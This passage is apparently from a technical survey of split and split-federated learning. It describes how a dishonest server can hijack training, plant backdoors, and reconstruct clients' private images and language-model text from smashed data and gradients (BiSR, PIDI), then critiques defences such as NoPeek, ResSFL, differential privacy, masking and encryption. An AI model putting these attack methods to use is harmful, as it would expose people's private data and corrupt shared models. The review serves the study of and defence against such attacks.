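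SplitOut requires the client to train the whole network, and an SFL client may have joined because it cannot do that. A smaller substitute network also detected every hijack, but the client had to train it on 75% of its data to keep false alarms on the two CIFAR datasets to 4% and 6%. Non-IID data could cause more false alarms, because gradients from a model trained on one client's data may not resemble those from an honest server that trains on every client's data. This is an inference, because the tests did not cover non-IID data.

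A more serious gap in these tests is that every attack starts with the first batch. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that SplitOut might mistake honest gradients from a later stage of training for an attack, and that no detector had dealt with a server that behaves honestly at first. The checks also have to run on the client, so a server operator who writes the client software, as the developer of a phone app would, can leave them out.

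### Backdoors planted by the server

To plant a backdoor, an attacker normally adds a trigger to some training images and labels them with a class of its choice. The server cannot do this to the clients' images, so *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested two other methods. The attacks mostly failed, even under conditions that favoured the attacker. The server knew the architecture of *g*, had as much data as each client, drawn from the same distribution, and used a trigger of 8 × 8 pixels.

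In the *surrogate client* attack, the server runs a client of its own on data in which half the images carry the trigger. It combines the honest client's loss with the surrogate's:

*L* = *α* *L*_honest + (1 − *α*) *L*_surrogate

The surrogate's loss does not depend on the honest client's smashed data, so by the chain rule the honest client receives the honest gradient multiplied by *α*. The trigger can therefore affect *g* only through changes in *h*.

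The success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The highest rate was 100%, on MNIST, with StripNet, a small convolutional network, cut after its first block. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, StripNet's highest rates were about 79%, and most other settings gave much lower rates. With ResNet-9 on MNIST, the rate stayed close to zero in all but two settings, where it reached at most 60%. Cutting the network deeper or adding clients usually weakened the attack. With a 4 × 4 trigger, the rate was at most 30% even on MNIST.

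Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the attack works on MNIST because a few convolutional layers leave a simple pattern almost intact. The trigger is still visible in the smashed data, so a poisoned *h* can respond to it without any change to *g*. If so, the shallow cuts that suit weak devices also make this attack easier.

For the second attack, the server trains two replicas of the full network on its own data, one clean and one with a backdoor. It then trains an autoencoder on pairs of smashed data from the replicas to turn clean smashed data into backdoored smashed data. During real training, it places the autoencoder between the cut and *h* and passes half of the clients' smashed data through it. The model kept its normal accuracy, but the backdoor's success rate was close to zero in most settings and no better than guessing in the rest. The gradient for a weight in *g* depends on the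 layer's input as well as on the gradient from the server, and the clients never feed in an image with the trigger.

Later attacks hijack *g* to make it respond to the trigger. Erdoğan and colleagues describe one such attack, from Yu and colleagues' *How to Backdoor Split Learning* (2023), in which the server attaches two classifiers to its encoder *e*. One learns the real task, and the other learns to tell whether a public image carries the trigger. The server then uses a discriminator to train *g* to resemble *e*, as in feature-space hijacking, so that *g* also learns to encode the trigger distinctly. SplitOut detected this attack in every run.

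The *steal, finetune and implant* attack also uses a copy of the client-side model to transfer the backdoor to the client. Khan and Michalas call it stealthy and say it needs few assumptions. They give no success rate, so their account does not show how far the attack overcomes the failures that Tajalli and colleagues measured.

A server can also plant a backdoor without altering the gradients it returns, so detectors that examine those gradients will miss it. In *Dullahan* (2024), which attacks split learning without label sharing, the server passively builds a substitute for the client-side model, uses it to find which values in the smashed data the trigger changes most, and puts the backdoor in its own layers.

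These attacks are elaborate because the main server does not have *g*. An operator that runs both SFL servers with unencrypted averaging can simply train the whole model on its own triggered images. The negative results of Tajalli and colleagues therefore don't show that this arrangement is safe.

### A dishonest server in federated learning

A federated learning server cannot substitute its own loss, because each client holds the whole model and computes the loss itself. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude in *SplitGuard* that training-hijacking does not exist in federated learning, since a client can measure the model's accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues say only that such checks can stop unsophisticated attacks.

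The server chooses the weights it sends out, so it can pick ones that make the clients' updates more revealing. Suppose the model starts with a fully connected layer. For a single example, the gradient for a neuron's weights equals the input multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. For a batch, the same division gives a blend of the examples that activate the neuron. A dishonest server could set the biases so that very few examples activate each neuron. Secure aggregation would mix in other clients' examples, though Shabbir and colleagues note that colluding parties may be able to bypass it.

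The server in federated learning can plant a backdoor more easily than the main server in SFL can, because it has the whole model and can train the backdoor in before sending the model out. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor.

### Does averaging over many clients slow the hijack?

Pasquini and colleagues argue that feature-space hijacking works equally well on SFL, because the server still controls what *g* learns. It may work better, they say, since the server receives more smashed data at a time and can train a steadier discriminator. They reason from the protocol, and the effect of averaging on the hijack appears to be untested. The rest of this comparison is also inference.

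Averaging should slow the hijack compared with sequential split learning. Suppose 100 clients share the 60,000 training images of MNIST and use batches of 64, so each has about ten batches. In sequential training, the shared *g* gets nearly 1,000 updates in one pass over the clients, roughly what Pasquini and colleagues needed, while each client receives only ten gradients. In SFL, the clients make their ten updates in parallel, and the averaged *g* moves about as far as ten sequential updates would take it. The hijack would then need about 100 rounds, and each client would receive about 1,000 gradients. A client running SplitGuard would therefore have far more evidence before the server could reconstruct its images.

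Averaging also spreads the hijack to other clients. If the server sends false gradients to only one of 100 equally weighted clients, the average keeps about a hundredth of the change to that client's weights, and every client receives it. To read one client's data without affecting the others, the server would have to finish within a single round. It therefore has reason to attack all clients at once, which gives more of them a chance to notice.

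None of this helps if the fed server is also dishonest. It can send the clients any weights in place of the average, including those of an encoder it has already learned to invert. A client knows only its own *g_k*, so it cannot tell whether the weights it receives are the true average. The main server could meanwhile return correct gradients, so SplitGuard would not detect the attack.

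## Fine-tuning pre-trained models across a split

Many organisations *fine-tune* a pre-trained model, training it further on their own data, rather than train a large model from scratch. When the model is split, fine-tuning makes it easier for the server to attack the client. The server usually has the starting weights already, because they are public or its operator supplied them, so it doesn't have to guess the client-side weights or build a substitute for them.

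The client updates its layers during training, so the server's copy of them goes out of date, but often only slightly. Many clients use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the fine-tuned weights as "not too far" from the pre-trained ones. Its attack, *bidirectional semi-white-box reconstruction* (BiSR), relies on this similarity.

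### How BiSR recovers text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The labels are therefore the input text shifted by one position. Sending them to the server would reveal the text, so split fine-tuning normally uses the U-shaped version. In BiSR, a passive server knows the pre-trained versions of the client's first and last layers, *g*₀ and *f*₀, and has some public text. The attack has three steps.

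1. **Learned inversion.** The server runs public text through *g*₀ and trains a small decoder to turn the activations back into tokens. It then applies the decoder to the client's smashed data *z*.
2. **Gradient matching.** The server already has *u* = *h*(*z*), and the client returns ∂*L*/∂*u*. The server guesses the labels, computes the gradient that *f*₀ would give for them, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the client's. Because the labels are the shifted input, better labels also mean a better copy of the input.
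3. **Smashed-data matching.** The server converts its current guess into *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It adjusts them until *g*₀ produces activations pointing in nearly the same direction as *z*, then replaces each vector with the closest token in the vocabulary.

Starting from the decoder's output makes the two searches much easier, since each begins near the right answer. The smashed data also keeps each position separate, so attackers can recover the order of the tokens, which they often cannot do from federated gradients.

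Chen and colleagues tested BiSR on three language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The client held the first six transformer blocks and those after the 27th. The public text consisted of news articles in which the researchers had replaced names, dates and similar details. The table gives the range of ROUGE-L scores over five datasets. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that the original and the copy share in the same order, and a perfect copy scores 100. For the "without pre-trained weights" column, the attacker trained a decoder using a client-side model that had the right structure but not the pre-trained weights.

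| Model | Decoder without pre-trained weights | BiSR, step 1 only | BiSR, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 32.6–60.3 | 65.1–95.9 | 92.6–99.6 |
| GPT2-large | 64.1–85.7 | 78.4–93.5 | 92.6–99.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 48.9–68.9 | 63.8–93.8 | 86.5–100.0 |

The searches help most when the private text is unlike the public text. LLaMA2's worst case was programming exercises, where the decoder recovered common words but missed much of the code and scored 65.1. Gradient matching raised the score to 83.0, and smashed-data matching raised it to 92.6.

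The public text used to train the decoder affects how much it recovers, but less than one might expect. A decoder trained on the altered news articles recovered about 96% of the sensitive details in the original articles, even though it had never seen the real names. When the researchers instead replaced the details with tags such as "person", recovery fell to 74%. Chen and colleagues say that a decoder trained on one dataset always scored above 50 on another, but their results include scores of 39 and 43 for news text.

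Moving the cut deeper gives limited protection. When Chen and colleagues moved it deeper through the early blocks of LLaMA2, the score of an older optimisation-based attack fell from over 60 to about 20, but the scores of BiSR's decoder and its smashed-data matching fell only slightly. A decoder trained for one cut also worked at other cuts, best at nearby ones. Gradient matching worked better when the client kept fewer of the last layers.

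Another experiment tested how far the weights can move before the attack fails. The client fine-tuned its own layers on programming data before split training began, and after 24,000 steps the norm of the adapter weights had grown by about two thirds. BiSR scored 95.1, compared with 93.2 without the extra training. It also scored 96.5 against Vicuna, a separately fine-tuned version of LLaMA2, using only LLaMA2's weights.

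A noise defense designed for language models spoiled the model without stopping BiSR. In this defense, the client adds noise to each token's embedding, then replaces the result with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues countered it with a decoder that combines several smaller decoders, each trained for a different noise level. They measured damage to the model by its *perplexity*, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. LLaMA2's perplexity was about 16 without noise. The weakest noise they tested doubled it to 32, and BiSR still scored 91. The strongest raised it to 139, and BiSR without the third step scored 72.

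All these tests used a single client. Chen and colleagues argue that the number of clients does not directly affect the leak. For SFL this seems likely, though it is an inference, because BiSR needs only that each client stay close to the same public starting point, whereas attacks that learn a substitute work less well when the clients' weights drift apart.

### Why a Toronto study found text hard to reconstruct

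*Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* (Yao and Li) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested six language models from the GPT, OPT, OpenChat, Qwen and Llama families. In the main tests, the client held only the first transformer layer. The server also had the pre-trained weights, but it had no text of its own and did not use the gradients. It ran a version of UnSplit that started from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones. UnSplit alternates between guessing the input and guessing the client-side weights. Gradient descent cannot adjust discrete tokens, so the server searched for embeddings and then picked the nearest tokens.

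In the first training iteration, when the server's copy was exact, the attack recovered 83% of GPT-2's tokens and between 12% and 44% of the other models'. In the second, it recovered 0.4% from GPT-2 and under 3% from each of the others. Fine-tuning with LoRA helped the attacker a little, but accuracy stayed below 12%.

This collapse can't be due to the server's copy going out of date, because a single update at Yao and Li's learning rate of 0.000005 barely changes the weights. They attribute much of it to *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. With dropout turned off, accuracy in the second iteration rose above 80% for GPT-2 and above 50% for OPT. This shows that dropout matters, but training normally uses it from the first iteration, so it is unclear why it blocked the attack only from the second. They also point to layer normalisation, saying that the client's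 layers update a mean and variance that the server does not have. Standard layer normalisation computes both afresh from each input, so this explanation is doubtful.

The length of the text had an equally large effect. The main tests used passages of 1,024 tokens. When Yao and Li shortened them to 128 tokens for GPT-2, the attack worked again in the second iteration, with over 80% accuracy. At 256 tokens, its accuracy was under 1%. Many private messages and medical notes are shorter than 128 tokens.

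Yao and Li argue that text is harder to reconstruct than images because the input has more dimensions and the first layer's output resembles it less. The average cosine similarity between input and first-layer output was 0.03 for GPT-2, compared with 0.24 for the small image network that UnSplit originally attacked. But an output can still contain information about the input when their similarity is low. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even a linear decoder scored 77 on activations from LLaMA2's sixth block, not far below their usual decoder's 84.

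The two studies differ mainly in what they let the server use. Yao and Li rule out trained decoders, arguing that a server with text similar to the client's would already know the private content. BiSR's results undermine this argument because a decoder trained on altered news articles recovered most of the text in Wikipedia entries and maths problems. BiSR also keeps the public weights fixed while it searches for the text, whereas UnSplit changes them and can settle on a wrong combination of weights and text. In one test on Llama 2, UnSplit matched the smashed data ten times more closely than in its successful GPT-2 run, yet recovered under 1% of the tokens.

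The Toronto results therefore show that one attack fails on long passages, but they do not support Yao and Li's broader conclusion that split learning can preserve privacy when fine-tuning language models. Their proposed defence, in which clients use public text for the first iteration (about 4,096 tokens in their setup), is similarly limited. It should stop UnSplit from exploiting the exact weights, but 24,000 training steps on other data did not weaken BiSR.

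### Split fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion

Public weights may be less useful for attacking image models than language models. Chen and colleagues trained a decoder on a pre-trained vision transformer for image classification, and its reconstructions became much worse as the client fine-tuned the model. Reconstructions from a decoder for RoBERTa, a language model of similar size, became only slightly worse over two passes through the data.

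Wang, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, found that public weights helped the attacker considerably when the model was Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. (Baochun Li also co-wrote the Toronto study.) Fine-tuning compresses each training image into a smaller array, adds noise, and trains a network called a *U-Net* to predict the noise. The U-Net has a series of "down" blocks followed by matching "up" blocks, and each down block sends its output both to the next block and directly to its matching up block. If the client holds the first two down blocks, it has to send the server the outputs of both. A deeper cut within the down blocks therefore sends the server more data, and the server always receives the first block's output.

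Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 4 to 20 images of one subject, such as a toy duck or a celebrity. They tried two attacks that used the pre-trained weights. The first started from a plain grey image and an empty prompt, and changed the image over 20,000 steps until its activations matched the client's. The reconstructed images looked about as good as those from an attacker who had the client's current weights. Longer prompts made the reconstructions worse because the empty prompt was then a poorer substitute.

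In the second attack, the server trained a decoder on a public collection of faces. The decoder recovered the rough appearance of the celebrities, but they were still hard to recognise, and it did worse on the toy and on a dog. Moving the cut from the first down block to the third raised the client's share of the trainable parameters from 6% to 36%. It also made the decoder's images blurrier and the images from the first attack's search clearer.

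The evidence that the search works is mostly visual. On brain scans, its images had a structural similarity of −0.23 to the originals, although Wang and colleagues could make out blurred structures. The short training may explain why the public weights remained useful here but not for the vision transformer, though neither study tested this.

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence that adjusts to the amount of information the cut reveals. Before fine-tuning, the client attacks itself by training a decoder on its own images. During training, it uses this decoder to measure the reconstruction error *R* for each image, then applies dropout to the compressed image before it enters the U-Net, which affects the output of every block. As they describe it, the dropout rate is

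*p* = 1/(1 + *e^R*)

so a low error, which means a high risk, gives a rate close to its maximum of 0.5. The rate would hardly vary in practice. Their public decoder had errors of 0.06 on brain scans and 0.17 on the toy duck, which would give rates of 0.48 and 0.46. The client's own decoder should have even smaller errors.

The measured protection was small. On brain scans, the defence raised the public decoder's error from 0.064 to 0.066 and lowered the structural similarity from 0.41 to 0.37. On the duck, the similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.37, so the defence weakened protection by that measure. Adding noise to the smashed data protected the scans much better, with an error of 0.116, but did more damage to the fine-tuned model. The adaptive defence added only 2% to 4% to the training time. Wang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion with a single cut, after the first down block, so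 the results do not show whether it adapts well to other cuts.

### Prompts and responses after fine-tuning

The client's text can also leak after training, when the client uses the split model to answer questions. The server then receives no gradients, so it cannot use BiSR's gradient matching. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) presents PIDI, an attack for this setting that recovers both the private prompt and the model's reply. The server has the pre-trained versions of the client's layers and collects the activations as the model generates one token at a time.

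To estimate the reply, the server passes its own output *u* through the pre-trained last layers *f*₀, which should choose mostly the same tokens as the client's fine-tuned *f*. It estimates the prompt with a decoder like BiSR's, trained on 50 examples. It then refines the whole text by matching the smashed data. This search is difficult for long texts, so PIDI divides the text into patches, solves them in order while holding the earlier ones fixed, and then adjusts them all together. The patches can be solved in order because activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens.

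Gu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on financial, medical and general text. On a combined measure for prompts and replies, PIDI scored between 0.80 and 0.99, while a version of BiSR without gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.85. Solving for the text in patches did better than searching the whole text at once in eight of the nine tests.

They also propose a defence, ADMI, which tries to move the client's layers away from their public versions. It adds two penalties to the training loss. One falls as the client's last layers disagree more with the pre-trained ones:

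*L*_D = 1/CrossEntropy(*f*₀(*u*), *f*(*u*))

The other limits how much the smashed data reveals about the input. A small network between *g* and the server turns each activation into a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*, draws a random value from that distribution, and converts it back into an activation to send. For each example, the penalty is

*L*_MI = ½ Σ (*μ*² + *σ*² − log *σ*² − 1)

where the sum runs over the dimensions of the activation. It pushes every input towards the same distribution, which leaves less information for the decoder to use.

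Training starts with a warm-up in which the client sends no gradients and the server's layers stay frozen. A small adapter passes gradients from the client's last layers back to its first layers, so the client can move both sets away from the public weights before full training. An earlier defence, DualGuard, replaced the server's layers with a simple projection during the warm-up. Gu and colleagues argue that this substitution harms the model and that the server's layers can later pull the client's layers back towards their starting point.

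Gu and colleagues report that ADMI resists PIDI and other inversion attacks with little loss of accuracy. Even if the client's weights move far enough from their pre-trained values, a server could still try to learn a substitute for them, as it does when a model trains from scratch. Moving the weights only keeps the server from using the pre-trained values as a starting point, so protection against this attack would have to come from the limit on what the smashed data reveals.

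## Protecting smashed data

A client can train its layers to reveal less, distort the smashed data before sending it, or encrypt it. *A Survey on Privacy Protection Techniques in Split Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation as the main protections for SFL. Differential privacy adds noise to the data, while the other two let a server compute on data it cannot read. Any method has to work from the first round, because the server can keep everything it receives and each client sends smashed data for the same images every round.

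### Training the client's layers to resist inversion

*NoPeek*, an early defence by Vepakomma and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss:

*L* = *L*_task + *α* DCor(*x*, *z*)

DCor is the *distance correlation* between the images and their smashed data. It compares the distance between each pair of images in a batch with the distance between their activation maps. The penalty is high when the two sets of distances are closely correlated, so *g* learns to weaken that correlation.

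*Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) tested NoPeek on MNIST against an inverse network trained on 5,000 images. The attack targeted only data that clients sent after training. As *α* rose, the reconstructed digits lost their slant and other individual features but stayed legible. The paper recommends NoPeek for cases where the class itself is sensitive, such as whether a patient has a disease. But because the digits could still be identified, the results suggest that NoPeek is better suited to cases where individual features are sensitive and the class is not.

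Li and colleagues gave NoPeek a harder test on CIFAR-100, with VGG-11 split after the second layer. Their attacker had the client-side weights and tried four inverse networks of increasing size. Without a defence, the best attack had a reconstruction error of 0.005, while a plain grey square would have an error of about 0.07. At NoPeek's strongest setting, the error was 0.051 against the smallest inverse network but only 0.019 against the best one, and the model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.1%. A test that used only the smallest network would have greatly overstated the protection.

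Their own defence, ResSFL, trains *g* against a simulated attacker. The client keeps an inverse network *r* and alternates between two steps.

1. It holds *g* fixed and trains *r* to reconstruct the client's images as well as it can.
2. It holds *r* fixed while client and server update *g* and *h* to reduce *L*(*h*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* SSIM(*r*(*g*(*x*)), *x*).

SSIM is structural similarity, so the second term penalises *g* whenever *r* produces a good copy. The client has to compute this term, because the calculation requires the original images. A small *r* offers little protection against a stronger attacker, but the largest *r* that Li and colleagues tried needs 76.2 million operations per image, over three times as many as the client-side model.

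ResSFL also adds a *bottleneck*, a pair of convolutional layers that reduces the 128 channels at the cut to eight and then restores them. On CIFAR-100, the bottleneck alone raised the error only to 0.013 and lowered accuracy by five points. Combining it with the simulated attacker gave much better results on both measures.

If clients start this training from random weights, the smashed data they send in the first epochs is poorly protected. *g* needs many updates before its output becomes hard to invert, and at first *r* reconstructs images too poorly to guide it. The clients send smashed data for every training image in the first epoch, so a server that saves this data can attack the whole dataset, however well the final model resists inversion.

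ResSFL therefore has a powerful client or an outside party train a resistant *g* beforehand on a different dataset, and all clients start from those weights. The clients then continue with the smallest inverse network, train it only once every five steps, and use a low learning rate for *g*. This adds 27% to the client's computation.

With a *g* prepared on CIFAR-10, the error on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.005 to 0.050, and accuracy fell by only one point, to 67.5%. Fine-tuning from the same weights without the simulated attacker gave an error of 0.022. The protection held throughout training, and the error was still 0.048 with 20 clients instead of two. Some of the accuracy may come from the extra CIFAR-10 images, which the defences that Li and colleagues compared with ResSFL did not use.

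The choice of preparation data matters greatly. When Li and colleagues prepared *g* on CIFAR-100 and moved it to CIFAR-10, the error was 0.005, and freezing *g* raised it only to 0.006. They suggest that resistance transfers from a dataset where it is hard to achieve to one where it is easier, but not the reverse. On a face dataset, ResSFL reached an error of 0.021 but reduced accuracy from 82% to 65%.

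Li and colleagues set 0.02 as the minimum error for a resistant model, which is too low because SDAR's reconstructions were still recognisable at 0.021. Even in ResSFL's best-known result, with an error of 0.050, the reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.547 to the originals.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one item of data can affect what an observer sees. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one item and any set of outputs *S*,

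Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The *privacy budget* *ε* limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. With *ε* = 0.1, an output can be at most 1.1 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. With *ε* = 2 the limit is 7.4 times, and with *ε* = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit at all. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, add Gaussian noise to the smashed data with a variance of

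*σ*² = 2*s*² log(1.25/*δ*)/*ε*²

where *s*, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the output can change when one item changes.

For smashed data, the item is a single image, and the server should hardly be able to tell which image the client used. The noise therefore has to hide the difference between any two images, including the differences that *h* uses to classify them, so a strong guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. In Pham and colleagues' test on MNIST, with five clients taking turns, a budget of *ε* = 2 reduced it from 99.2% to about 73%.

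When only one of the five clients added noise, its accuracy was even lower, at 66%, while the others stayed at 98.8%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since the server trained mostly on clean smashed data and lost what it had learned from the noisy client. They propose that the server add noise to copies of the clean smashed data and train on those too. SFL-V2, which is also prone to forgetting, could have the same problem.

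The formula covers one release, but a client sends smashed data for the same image every epoch. Under the standard composition rule, *T* releases with budget *ε* each have a total budget of at most *Tε*. In Thapa and colleagues' setup of 200 rounds, *ε* = 0.1 per release adds up to 20. A tighter version of the rule gives about 9 with a slightly larger *δ*, which still allows a ratio of over 7,000. A reported *ε* therefore means little unless it covers all of training. Adding noise to the smashed data also does not protect the labels or the uploaded *g_k*.

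### Random masks instead of noise

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* compares noise with a method called PM-SFL. The tests used ResNet-18 and divided CIFAR-100 among 100 clients. With a privacy budget of *ε* = 5 for the smashed data, the images could still be reconstructed despite the noise. A budget of 0.1 blocked the attack but reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 38.9%.

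PM-SFL makes the client-side model itself random. The weights of the client's layers start at random values, or pre-trained ones if available, and never change. Clients instead learn which weights to keep.

1. Each weight has a score *s*, and *θ* = sigmoid(*s*) is the probability of keeping it.
2. For each batch, the client draws a mask *M* of ones and zeros with these probabilities and computes the smashed data using only the weights that *M* keeps.
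3. The client uses the gradient from the server to adjust the scores.
4. At the end of the round, the client draws another mask and uploads it. The server averages the clients' masks to get the new *θ*.

The upload needs only one bit per weight. PM-SFL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.0%, almost the same as without protection. But masks can work badly when clients have very different data. On a handwriting dataset with one writer per client, shared masks reached 68% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary SFL. Letting each client keep some of its masks private raised accuracy to 82%.

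The evidence for privacy is weaker. The tested attack searches for an image that matches both the gradients and the smashed data, and its results are reported as pictures, without error scores. The server knows *w* and *θ*, so it could draw its own masks and train an inverse network to handle them, but the tests do not include this attack. The fine-tuning attack BiSR overcame a similar kind of randomness with a decoder that combined several noise levels. PM-SFL's masks may also become more predictable during training, as *θ* moves towards 0 or 1.

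The theory does not fill this gap. One theorem gives a lower limit for the reconstruction error, based on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that the paper describes as singular. A singular matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, so the limit could be zero too. Another theorem says that masking strengthens differential privacy, changing the budget to

*ε*_amp = ln((1 − *c^d*)*e^ε* + *c^d*)

where every keep probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, with *c* below 0.5. If *d* is the number of masked weights, *c^d* is practically zero for any real network. With only 100 weights, the budget already falls by less than 10⁻³⁰. The theorem also requires the client to add Laplace noise first, although PM-SFL aims to avoid adding noise.

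### Averaging clients together

*Guarding the Middle* (February 2026) protects U-shaped SFL with KD-UFSL. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its images before passing them through *g*. The parameter server, which plays the role of the fed server, puts clients into groups of at least *k* and averages the smashed data within each group. Only the average goes through *h*. Every client in the group receives the same output and computes a loss using its own labels.

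With ten clients, *k* = 3 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the structural similarity of the reconstructions from 0.949 to 0.547 and raised their error from 0.007 to 0.086. Noise alone lowered the similarity only to 0.922, and averaging alone to 0.752. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 2.5 points, a surprisingly small drop given that *h* has to learn from blends of unrelated images. Pham and colleagues found that, at the same privacy level, adding noise to the images reduces leakage more than adding it at the cut, but also lowers accuracy much more.

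We can learn little about the defence from most of the other results. With ResNet-50 and a small convolutional network, the attack already failed on undefended smashed data, so the defence had almost nothing to prevent. The attack on KD-UFSL was also weak. According to the attack's formula, the server trains the inverse network on smashed data without noise or averaging and applies it to protected data. An attacker who knew about the defence would train on noisy averages instead. *Guarding the Middle* also reports the amount of noise but no value of *ε*, so its results do not establish a particular privacy guarantee.

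Averaging moves some of the risk to the parameter server, which sees each client's noisy smashed data before it computes the average. If the parameter server colludes with the main server, only the noise on the images still protects the clients' data.

### Sending fewer numbers

*LightSplit* (May 2026) reduces the smashed data to a smaller set of numbers. Before training, the server draws a random matrix *R* with *d* rows and *k* columns, where *d* is the number of values in *z* and *k* is much smaller. The columns are *orthonormal*, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The client sends

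*z̃* = *Rᵀz*

and the server computes *Rz̃* to get back *d* values for *h*. This recovers the part of *z* that lies in the space spanned by *R*'s columns and loses the rest. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so different classes should remain separate. In another version, the server trains a small network to convert *z̃* back into *d* values, which improves accuracy on harder tasks but cannot recover the lost information.

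Projection alone leaves differences between images of the same class. LightSplit therefore adds a loss that pulls their projections together:

*L*_WCC = Σ*_c* (1/*n_c*) Σ*_i* ‖*z̃_i* − *μ_c*‖²

where *n_c* is the number of images of class *c* in the batch, and *μ_c* is the average of their projections. The client computes this loss, so the labels stay private. The server should then learn roughly what a typical member of a class looks like, but not what a particular image looks like.

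The table shows how well SDAR reconstructed CIFAR-10 images at level 4 in the U-shaped version. Each defence reduced the smashed data to an eighth of its size. The learned compressor is a convolutional layer trained for the task.

| Defence | MSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| Learned compressor | 0.019 | 0.68 |
| LightSplit, projection only | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| LightSplit, weak class loss (weight 0.01) | 0.026 | 0.37 |
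| LightSplit, stronger class loss (weight 0.1) | 0.019 | 0.53 |

The stronger class loss protected images less by both of these measures but more by a third, which compares images using a neural network's features. LightSplit also made FORA's reconstructions worse, whereas the learned compressor made them slightly better. Sending fewer numbers is therefore not enough to protect images, since a compressor may keep the information the attacker needs.

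The UnSplit test is less informative. LightSplit raised UnSplit's error by 27% on MNIST and 9% on Fashion-MNIST, but the results were identical for every compression ratio and random matrix, and the reconstructed images were completely black. The attack seems to have failed by producing the same output each time, so its error does not measure how much information the smashed data still contained.

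At compression ratios from 8 to 32, LightSplit lost about 3 to 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 8 on CIFAR-100. With five clients and 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 32 reduced traffic at the split point from 153 to 5 gigabytes. The SDAR and accuracy tests used different networks, so the privacy gain and the accuracy loss were not measured on the same model.

These accuracy figures come from clients that share one *g*. When each client had its own, the class loss did much more damage, in one case reducing accuracy by 70% of its original value. SFL lies between these cases, because clients' versions of *g* diverge during a round and then merge again. The attacker in these tests knows *R* and reverses the projection as far as possible, but otherwise runs each attack unchanged. LightSplit offers no formal guarantee and does not protect labels or uploaded weights.

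### Computing on encrypted activations

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers that it cannot read. *Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) applies it to U-shaped split learning with one client. The client encrypts *z* and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by the weights of a linear layer and adds the biases. Only the client has the key, so it decrypts the result and computes the prediction and the loss. Without the key, the server cannot use any of the passive reconstruction attacks on *z*.

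However, the server can run only one linear layer, because non-linear operations are difficult to compute on encrypted data. The client has to run all the other layers, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the model. In Khan and colleagues' test on heartbeat signals, encryption reduced accuracy by 2.65%. Removing a fully connected layer to save computation had already reduced it more, from 98.9% to 92.8%.

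*Split Without a Leak* (2023) describes a further complication in training. The server calculates its weight updates from encrypted activations, so its weights become encrypted too. It has to send them to the client, adding noise to keep them private. With many clients, a shared *h* would probably need a shared key, because ordinary schemes cannot combine numbers encrypted under different keys. Any client could then give the key to the server.

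Encryption also adds to traffic that is already heavy. *Love or Hate?* (2023) reports that a similar heartbeat model averages 316.9 Mb of traffic per epoch without encryption. Encryption is still attractive because some of that model's unencrypted activation maps closely resemble the original signal. According to *LightSplit*, cryptographic methods increase computation by orders of magnitude and are unsuitable for weak clients.

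*Function secret sharing* lets the servers run more of the network. It splits a function *f* into two shares, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that add up to *f* but do not reveal it individually. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) uses two servers that each hold one share. The client adds a random mask *a* to its activations *z* and sends *z* + *a* to both servers. The shared function also removes the mask, so the servers' results add up to the correct result for *z*, although neither server sees *z*. The servers use function shares for non-linear layers. For fully connected layers, they use another technique based on random numbers prepared in advance.

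Khan, Budzys and Michalas argue, based on a security analysis, that this protocol stops PCAT and FORA. Their analysis assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, so the protection would be lost if one company ran both. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, the protocol matched the accuracy of an earlier protocol that revealed the labels. It needed less time and communication than applying function secret sharing to the whole network, an approach they call impractical for training.

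### Why secure aggregation does not hide smashed data

In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each upload looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the uploads. This works for federated learning because the server needs only the sum.

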